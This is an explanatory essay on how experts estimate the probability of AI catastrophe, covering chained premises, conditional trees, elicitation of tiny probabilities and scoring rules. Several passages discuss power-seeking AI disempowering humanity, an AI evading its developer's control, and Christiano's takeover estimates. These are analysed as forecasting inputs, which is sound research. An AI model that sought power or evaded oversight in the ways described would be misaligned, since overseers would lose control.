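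His reviewers disagreed far more widely. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the six premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, which suggests that he didn't trust the multiplication to capture everything he believed. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth, and ended up with an overall risk of 0.00002%.

### How a long chain can understate the risk

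Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the ways that breaking a forecast into steps produces probabilities that are too low. His main example was Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the process into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the late stages using his existing opinion of Trump, when he should have asked what he would think of a candidate who had already got through the early ones.

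An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control and institutions are weak, in which case each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. Otherwise each step has a 30% chance. Averaged over the two cases, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying 60% by itself four times gives 13%. The true answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33%.

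The correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%. They rise because each step that happens is evidence that the world is the dangerous kind. A forecaster who gives the fourth step 60% is ignoring the evidence that the first three would provide.

Yudkowsky also complained that people leave out alternative routes to the same outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Six stages at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 50% to less than 2%, so someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

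Yudkowsky also singled out the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he knew of only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to update far enough on an imagined event, and admitted that an early version of his model had so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failing. But he still thought breaking a problem into steps was better than guessing. He argued that businesses routinely estimate how many potential customers will get through each step to a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure.

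The business example is weaker support than it looks, because a company can count how many people got through each step last month, while there are no past cases of AI systems disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in his report. To check whether the number of premises was driving his answer, he reduced the argument to three:

1. People can build APS systems by 2070 (65%).
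2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%).
3. The dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

The product is again about 5%. This is only mild reassurance, because he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent. He also pointed out that a short list can leave requirements unstated without removing them, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen.

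Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he added that 77% still seemed a bit too low to him, probably because he hadn't fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. Shortening the chain of premises didn't bring the two men closer together, and no change of method would remove their disagreement, which is mostly about AI.

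Soares also thought the argument should be reversed, so that survival is the outcome that requires several things to go right. This choice greatly changes the estimates of people who favour middling probabilities. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the risk is 33% when catastrophe requires all five and 67% when survival does. Which version is more natural depends on whether the world can recover from its mistakes. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and provoke bans, recalls and new rules, so a catastrophe would require many safeguards to fail. Soares expected few useful warnings and a poor response to them, so a single serious failure could be enough.

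### How a list of causes can overstate it

Adding up separate causes tends to produce the opposite error. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. They suggested that people judge the probability of a description, and that a more detailed description of the same event brings more supporting evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support someone finds for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, their judged probability of A is

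s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting an event into named parts increases the total probability people give it, an effect called unpacking. When Tversky and Koehler asked people for the chance that a death was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%.

The same effect can occur in estimates of AI risk. Carlsmith's 5% covers only AI that seeks power for itself, so anyone estimating the total risk from AI has to add other causes, such as people using AI to seize power. A forecaster who says 5% when asked for the total might give 3% to power-seeking AI, 2% to engineered pandemics, 2% to an AI-assisted dictatorship and 2% to everything else, which add up to 9%. The higher figure may be the better one, since the list may have reminded the forecaster of a real danger, but the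 two totals are inconsistent and the forecaster has to revise one.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was reportedly 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one.

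The difference between the two medians is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same two medians came up again in the much larger 2023 survey. Medians can jump by chance when people prefer round numbers. If 49% of a group answers 10% and everyone else answers 5%, the median is 5%, but if two more people in every hundred switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

One plausible reason, from support theory, is that "inability to control" suggests a specific scenario, while "AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one. But some respondents may have assumed the loss of control and estimated only what would follow from it, which would also give a higher number. A cleaner test would ask one group for the total probability and another for the probability of each cause separately, including "anything else", then compare the total with the sum. Until then, anyone who quotes 5% or 10% as the view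 of AI researchers should say which question the researchers were answering.

### Uncertainty about the premises

Carlsmith gave the third premise a single probability, 40%, although he was very unsure how hard it would be to make APS systems safe. Some forecasters therefore give each premise a range, as the AI Futures Project does with its model's parameters.

Suppose the right probability is equally likely to be 10% or 70% for each of Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, and 35% or 95% for his fourth. The averages are still 40% for the third and fifth and 65% for the fourth. If the three probabilities vary independently and the other three premises stay fixed, the eight equally likely combinations give risks of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1.2%, 1.2%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 8.5% and 23%. Their mean is still 5.1%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means.

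The median, however, is about 2.2%, and six of the eight cases fall below the mean. A single premise with a low probability is enough to make the product small. Some writers conclude that the risk from AI is probably very low and that average estimates probably overstate it.

The conclusion follows from the model, but it doesn't reduce the risk. If a building has a 95% chance of being perfectly sound and is otherwise certain to collapse tonight, anyone who sleeps in it has a 5% chance of dying. Likewise, a person deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe should use the mean of 5.1%, because they can't find out in advance which of the eight cases is real. More than half of that mean comes from the one case where the risk is 23%.

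The result also depends on the premises being independent, which is doubtful. If AI is harder to make safe than expected, damaging failures and the failure to contain them both become more likely. If the probabilities of the three uncertain premises are always all high or all low, the risk is either 0.2% or 23%, and the mean rises to 11.6%. This is another form of the multiple-stage fallacy, because 40% was no longer the right figure for the fifth premise once the third and fourth had come true. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges himself and noted that it misses some of these correlations.

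### Finding the early events that matter

A wide distribution shows where better information would help. If a forecaster thinks the risk is either 0.2% or 23%, and some event in the next few years would reveal which, that event deserves attention now.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the difficulty of choosing such events as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about next year can have a clear answer but little bearing on extinction, while a question about extinction itself may take decades to settle. Their simplest remedy is a cluster of early-warning questions. For a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040, experts in 2015 picked three early signs that they expected to correlate strongly with the outcome but weakly with one another, so that each would add information.

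Conditional trees go further. They put the early events in order, and forecasters estimate the final risk at the end of every branch. The following invented tree branches first on whether AI can do AI research without human help by the end of 2028, and then on whether an AI system evades its developer's control for a month by the end of 2030.

| AI does research alone by 2028 | AI evades control by 2030 | Chance of this branch | Risk of catastrophe on this branch | Contribution to total risk |
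|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 28% | 5.6 points |
| Yes | No | 30% | 8% | 2.4 points |
| No | Yes | 10% | 12% | 1.2 points |
| No | No | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **10%** |

The forecaster currently estimates the risk at 10%. The estimate will rise to 16% if AI does research alone by 2028 and fall to 4% if it doesn't. These outcomes are equally likely, and either would move the estimate by six points. The evasion question has a 30% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to about 23%, while a no would lower it to about 4.6%. The average change, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 7.6 points. The evasion question is therefore somewhat more informative, but its answer comes two years later, when there may be less time to act on it.

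A dramatic event can be a poor choice of question if it is unlikely to happen. If an event has a 2% chance of happening and would raise the risk from 10% to 30%, learning whether it happens moves the estimate by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, because the answer will almost always be no and a no barely lowers the estimate.

Trees also help forecasters find inconsistencies in their beliefs. A forecaster's current estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates they would give after each possible answer to a question in the tree, weighted by how likely each answer is. If a yes would raise their estimate, a no must lower it. If they expect to raise their estimate after either answer, it should already be higher.

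Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether anything they do would change it. The answers can be misread, though. Forecasters might give a higher risk of catastrophe if governments sign an emergency AI treaty than if they don't. This may only be because they expect governments to sign such a treaty after something has gone badly wrong, and the treaty itself might still reduce the danger.

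### Adding arrival dates

Carlsmith's first premise covers only one date on a timeline, with a 65% chance of APS systems by 2070. If he were certain they would arrive by then and left the other premises unchanged, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to only 7.9%. A shorter timeline alone therefore can't raise his estimate to Soares's 77%.

The other premises probably would change, because an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. In reply to a question from Carlsmith, Soares said that he would be much more hopeful if AGI came after 2070. To allow for this, a forecaster can split the timeline into periods and add up

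chance that AGI arrives in the period × risk of catastrophe by the deadline if it does.

Here is an invented example with a deadline of 2070.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk by 2070 if it arrives then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| 2031–2045 | 40% | 15% | 6 points |
| 2046–2070 | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Later or never | 20% | 0% | 0 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **13%** |

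If new evidence moves 20 points of probability from 2031–2045 to the years before 2030, the total risk rises to 16%. A forecaster who tracks only the chance of AGI by 2070 would miss this change, because that chance stays at 80%.

Arrival dates affect risk estimates even more when the deadline is close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If both assigned a 30% risk of catastrophe to such an arrival, their timelines alone would give risks of around 6% and more than 15%. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems are likely to treat people, so their conditional risks differ too.

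The final event in the calculation needs its own date. Zvi distinguishes four events: the arrival of a given AI system, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Months or years could pass between these, so the risk of extinction by 2030 may be well below the risk that humanity has lost control by then.

### Christiano's probabilities

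Paul Christiano's November 2026 forecasts show why each of these details matters. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military.

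The table combines his interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) with his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

| Event | Condition | Period | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | None | Next year | More like 10% than 1% |
| Takeover | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them significantly | Next year | Significantly more than 10% |
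| Superintelligence | No slowdown | Next year | Maybe 1 in 3 |
| Takeover | None | Next three years | "High risk", with no number |
| Takeover | People build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Not specified | Something like a coin flip |

His 10% chance of takeover allows for the possibility that developers slow down, while his one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that they don't. Dividing the first by the second gives 30%, but that isn't his chance that superintelligence would take over, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. His full-speed estimate of takeover is a better match for the one in three. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, those two figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed has a chance of well over 30% of taking over in that year.

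*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned Christiano's comparison, "more like 10% than 1%", into a single figure. The comparison gives only an order of magnitude, and someone whose estimate was 6% or 15% could have said the same. Christiano told his lecture audience that he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events to draw on, so any number would be somebody's subjective opinion.

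His estimates are also for takeover, which need not kill everyone. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and considered a takeover terrible even if they didn't. To turn his figures into a probability of existential catastrophe, a reader needs a further judgement like Carlsmith's sixth premise. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise hardly changes the number, but the probability of human extinction could be much lower.

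Even so, Christiano's estimate is far higher than Carlsmith's original one. A 5% risk spread evenly from 2021 to 2070 is about 0.1% a year, roughly a hundredth of what Christiano now gives for the next year. Carlsmith never claimed the risk was evenly spread, and he had already doubled his estimate by 2022. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects changes in AI since then. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to METR's findings and to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

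## Eliciting and checking very small probabilities

When the Forecasting Research Institute gave some of the XPT's questions to the public, it found that people who put the chance of human extinction at 5% on one form can put it at 1 in 15 million on another.

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median answers fell between those of the XPT's superforecasters and its experts. The institute then gave the same group a new form. The form began with a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe.

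| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two answers imply very different values for preventing the same event. If removing a 5% risk of extinction is worth $750 billion to a government, then by the same reasoning removing a 1-in-15-million risk is worth only $1 million.

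At least one set of answers must be a poor measure of what these people believed. The survey can't show which, or why the answers differ, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and people may take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

The examples probably had a large effect, since both new medians are close to the 1-in-10-million example about the future president. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He said they may be badly calibrated, or they may be trying to say that the risk is very low.

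Percentages could distort answers in the other direction, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. Karger mentioned a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance, she said maybe 15%.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. One group would see rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see only fairly common events in the 1-in-X format, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give tiny answers if the rare examples caused the drop, and the second group should if the format did.

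As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the new form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, giving a personal opinion in the same comments, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new form lowered the XPT experts' 3% estimate for AI-caused extinction by a factor of only 1,000, the new estimate would be 1 in 33,000.

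Superforecasters gave tiny numbers even when asked for percentages. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so their 0.38% for 2100 probably wasn't just the smallest number that came to mind. But tournament participants had anchors too, because the XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Without a test on experts, nobody knows how far to adjust their estimates, but the survey is a good reason to distrust a percentage from someone who had never thought about the question.

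### Why people ignore or exaggerate rare events

Karger and colleagues connect this instability to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to ignore a very unlikely event when nobody draws attention to it, and to give it too much weight once somebody asks about it. A survey about extinction draws attention to it, so researchers will mostly see the second error.

In 1992, Kahneman and Tversky fitted a formula to the weight w that people give to a probability p when they choose between gambles:

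w = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ at 0.69, their estimate for losses, people treat a 50% chance as about 45%, a 1% chance as 4% and a 0.1% chance as 0.84%. Extending the curve to a one-in-a-million chance gives a weight 72 times the actual probability, though their experiments didn't test probabilities that small.

The formula describes how people make choices when they know the probabilities. Someone who knows that a loss has a 0.1% chance may still pay to avoid it as if the chance were 0.84%. A forecaster doesn't know the probability and has to estimate it, so the formula at most suggests that estimates for very rare events will tend to be too high.

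Forecasts of ordinary events partly support this. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) notes that experts, experienced forecasters and laypeople have all often given some probability to nearly impossible outcomes. The form used in the mpox project may have contributed, because it didn't let forecasters assign zero to any range of outcomes. The paper suggests interviewing people who do and don't make this error to find out what causes it.

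### Better ways to ask

People also sometimes underestimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so a single comparison reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4.

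The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, proposed testing this method more widely. Forecasters would say whether the risk in question is higher or lower than a known risk, such as a lightning strike. The method worked for Rodriguez because she knew something about both lightning and wasps. It could fail for AI-caused extinction, where many people have no idea which known risk is comparable and may just copy one of the examples.

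Stan Pinsent, commenting on the proposal, suggested using the 1-in-X format and asking for the order of magnitude first. A forecaster would choose between ranges such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then narrow it down. This doesn't require any knowledge of lightning, but the list of ranges could become an anchor too. If it stops at 1 in 10,000, someone who means "practically impossible" will choose the lowest range. Organisers could check for this by giving different groups lists of different lengths.

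When the outcome is a quantity, such as a number of deaths, Karger and colleagues recommend reversing the question. The organiser names a probability, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the forecaster gives the number of deaths that has that probability. Forecasters can then think about death tolls instead of inventing a tiny probability. They can also estimate a rare event through a series of conditional steps, which keeps most of their answers from falling below 1%, but this introduces the problems with long chains that Yudkowsky described.

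Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought the XPT needed more questions between catastrophe and extinction. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, a loss of about 99.99994%. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, but even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive. He expected separate questions about each level of loss to lower forecasters' estimates of extinction, because they would have to consider how the last few hundred thousand people would die.

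Organisers can also show forecasters what their answers imply. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics, Pinsent would point out that this attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics and ask whether they mean it. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in one of those years, a contradiction that an organiser can find without knowing anything about war.

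Applying this check to the XPT superforecasters' medians shows a sharp rise in the implied annual risk. One in a million over the eight years or so to the end of 2030 is about 0.00001% a year. Reaching 0.38% by 2100 requires an average of about 0.005% a year after that, more than 400 times as much. The two medians can be consistent, since someone can reasonably think that AI is harmless now and will become dangerous later. But a superforecaster who gave both answers should be able to explain the increase, and anyone who can't has probably misjudged at least one of them.

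Consistency is still a weak test, because a forecaster can divide every answer by 1,000 and remain consistent. Karger and colleagues also propose practice in simulated worlds, which would allow a test of accuracy. A researcher could build a simulated epidemic that kills everyone in 1 of every 10,000 runs, let forecasters study how it works, and compare their estimates with the true figure. Some simulations would settle down after a shock and others would spiral out of control, so forecasters could practise telling the two apart. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to transfer skills from one kind of problem to another. Someone who becomes accurate about simulated epidemics may be no better at estimating risks from AI.

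Most of these remedies were still proposals when their authors described them. In 2024, Karger described early results from a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. Some methods had produced more accurate answers about rare events than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. He also didn't know whether people do better on such questions when they think hard or answer right away.

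### Scoring small probabilities

Forecasters have little reason to work out whether a risk is 0.1% or 1% if the scoring rule barely distinguishes between the two. The two most common proper rules differ a great deal in this respect. Write f for the probability that a forecaster gives to an event. The Brier score is the squared error:

(1 − f)² if the event happens, and f² if it doesn't.

This is the single-outcome form. Karger and colleagues use a version that is twice as large. The logarithmic score, written as a loss so that lower is better for both rules, is

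−ln f if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

| | Forecast of 0% | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss if the event happens | 1 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Brier loss if it doesn't | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic loss if the event happens | Infinite | 6.91 | 4.61 |
| Logarithmic loss if it doesn't | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |

If the true probability is p, a forecaster who says f can expect to lose more than one who says p. The expected excess is

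- Brier: (f − p)²
- logarithmic: p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

When the true probability is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the expected excess loss is about 0.00008 under the Brier rule and 0.0067 under the logarithmic rule. Because the two rules use different scales, each figure is easier to interpret beside the loss from misjudging a fair coin. Giving heads a 51% chance has an expected excess Brier loss of 0.0001, which is more than the loss from the tenfold error on the rare event. Under the logarithmic rule, the tenfold error produces about the same loss as giving heads a 56% chance.

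The logarithmic rule also penalises underestimates of rare events more heavily than overestimates. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.014 higher than for an accurate forecast. This is about twice the excess for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1%. The Brier rule penalises the two mistakes equally.

Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks, partly because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible if it then happens. In the XPT, about 4% of the forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and nearly all of them came from superforecasters. No evidence could change the mind of someone who really believed the probability was zero, so most of these forecasters presumably meant "too small to bother with". A tournament can avoid infinite penalties by setting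 a minimum forecast of, say, 0.01%, but then nobody can report a lower probability.

Some scholars want to penalise underestimates of existential risk much more than overestimates, since a missed catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues object that forecasters would then have a reason to exaggerate, and that researchers would lose credibility once people noticed. They think policymakers should get the honest probability first and then decide how much worse one error is than the other. If policymakers ignore anything below 1%, researchers should explain why smaller risks matter and leave the forecasts alone. This seems right, because readers can't use forecasts they know are inflated by an unknown amount.

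### How many questions a test would need

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to every event in a long list, another gives 1%, and the first is right. Each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each event that does happen divides them by ten. On average, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.0067 per question, the same number as the excess logarithmic loss. The number of independent questions needed for evidence of 20 to 1 is therefore about

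ln 20 / 0.0067 ≈ 450.

| True probability | Rival forecast | Independent questions for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 150 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 450 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | About 4,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | About 450,000 |

A forecaster who answers 100 suitable questions a year would need four and a half years for the second row and about 4,500 years for the last.

These are averages, and a single event can change the result. If 450 questions each have a true probability of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that none of the events happens, which gives odds of 59 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster. There is a 29% chance that exactly one happens, and the odds are then only about 6 to 1. There is roughly a 1 in 13 chance that two or more happen, and the odds then favour the worse forecaster.

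The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with rare disasters. A war between major powers could cause a financial crash, a cyberattack on a power grid and a famine in the same year. A forecaster who had given each of these events 0.1% would appear to have made several very bad forecasts, though in a sense their only mistake was missing the war. The same connection makes a long run of correct forecasts in quiet years weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

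Questions with known frequencies avoid much of this. Researchers can immediately check whether 1 in 70,000 is a good estimate for wasp stings, because data already exist for hundreds of millions of people. Karger suggests testing people on risks such as death from lightning or falling fridges to find out which ways of asking work best. Such a test can show whether someone understands the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but not whether they understand AI, for which there are no such data.

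Calibration is easier to measure at moderate probabilities, but good calibration there is little evidence of accuracy at very small ones. In a three-year geopolitical tournament, thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average, mostly in their most confident forecasts. That is an excellent result for events with a 70% chance, but an error of three points would be 30 times as large as a 0.1% risk.

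Using a formula to extend a forecaster's record to very small probabilities also quickly becomes unreliable. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are slightly too moderate, so that the logarithm of the true odds is always 1.1 times the logarithm of the odds they give. When they say 10%, the true probability is 8.2%, and getting 20-to-1 evidence of the difference would take over 1,500 questions at that level. When they say one in a million, the true probability is about one in four million. If the factor were 1.3, it would be about one in 63 million. Nobody has checked that a single factor applies across the whole range.

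A forecaster's track record is some evidence of how far to trust their estimate of extinction risk. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of 60 independent events and none of them happens, their 5% is probably too high, because the chance of that result would be less than 5% if they were right. An organiser could reasonably trust that person's 5% for extinction less. But two forecasters with equally good records on probabilities between 5% and 95% can differ by a factor of 1,000 about extinction, and their records can't show who is closer.

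The XPT's results so far don't help choose between them either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. It also reports that simple rules, such as predicting no change, did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who dismisses every unlikely event will score well on such questions until one of the events occurs.

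### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some tiny probabilities come from a calculation, as when physicists work out whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters is

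P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate of the risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change that estimate.

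A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large database of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

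Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into theory, model and calculation. An asteroid forecast, for example, relies on a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies matter and where they are, and a calculation of their paths. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculation a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. That leaves about a 1.2% chance of a flaw, twelve times the figure in the first example.

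The formula is a strong objection to some very low estimates of AI risk. Using Carlsmith's six premises, David Thorstad puts the overall risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Suppose that figure doesn't yet allow for mistakes in his reasoning, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that he badly misjudged the premises and Carlsmith's 5% is about right. His estimate should then be at least 0.05%, 2,500 times higher. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million for AI is even harder to defend. Someone with a 1% chance of being wrong about why AI is safe could hold that view only if the risk were below 1 in 300,000 even when they are wrong.

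Uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower a probability too. Ord and colleagues reply that when an argument gives one in a billion, almost any other estimate will be higher. Correcting for possible flaws tends to lower very high estimates. Nate Soares's answers to Carlsmith's shorter argument multiply to 77%. If there is a 20% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total falls to about 64%. The possibility of a flaw often matters much less for estimates near the middle of the scale.

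Ord and colleagues argue that the formula still allows very small probabilities, even though no argument is certain to be sound, because a second, independent argument can help. If two arguments each put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about two in a billion. But the arguments have to be independent. If both rely on a theory with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk can't fall much below one in 10 million.

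The hardest part is choosing P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. In a lottery with 10 million tickets and one winner, the argument that a given ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance could contain a mistake, but giving every ticket a one-in-a-million chance for that reason would make the chances add up to ten. When an argument fails, the forecaster has to fall back on whatever else they know, which for the lottery is the number of tickets. Forecasters of AI risk have no such number, only the disagreement among people who have studied the question, so a fallback estimate of one in a million is hard to justify.

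### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events, doubts that forecasting tournaments help much with such risks. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, thinks tournaments can help. In 2013 the two tried to settle their differences in a joint paper but never finished it.

Part of Taleb's case is that tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen, while the harm depends on how bad it is. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance to a pandemic that kills more than a million people. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of exceeding a size x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), where a low α means that extreme cases are relatively common. If α is greater than 1, the average size of the events above a threshold K is

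αK / (α − 1).

With α at 2, the average pandemic above the threshold kills 2 million people. With α at 1.1, it kills 11 million, or about 7 million after capping the toll at the world's population. The two forecasters would get the same score on the yes-or-no question, though one expects more than three times as many deaths. Past data may not show which forecaster is right, because most of the expected deaths come from pandemics so large that a short record may not contain one.

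Taleb concludes that institutions should worry less about estimating the probability of such events and more about surviving them, much as drivers can wear seat belts without knowing their chance of a crash. He would accept many false alarms to avoid one ruinous loss, and favours making systems "antifragile", so that they gain from shocks or at least don't collapse.

Tetlock accepts that warning people about systemic risk is different from making accurate forecasts, and he sees the two as complementary. But he disagrees that anyone can do without probabilities. Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, explain that the joint paper collapsed partly because he didn't see antifragility as an alternative to estimating them. Protecting institutions against every extreme event would be extremely expensive, so somebody has to decide which protections come first. A government that spends $10 billion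 on asteroids and nothing on engineered pandemics has implicitly made a judgement about their relative risk.

Tetlock's side also concedes that it is unclear how much the methods that produced superforecasters can improve estimates of rare, high-impact events. The best evidence that they can help comes from events that are uncommon but far more likely than one in a million. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, so expertise can help with slow changes over decades. But nuclear proliferation had already happened several times, so the forecasters could study earlier cases.

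Taleb's point about the size of losses applies less to extinction than to other disasters, because an extinction question has only two outcomes and everyone agrees how many people die in the worse one. The point applies much more to the XPT's catastrophe questions, which covered any death toll from 10% of humanity upwards. For extinction, the disagreement is about whether probability forecasts are good enough to use.

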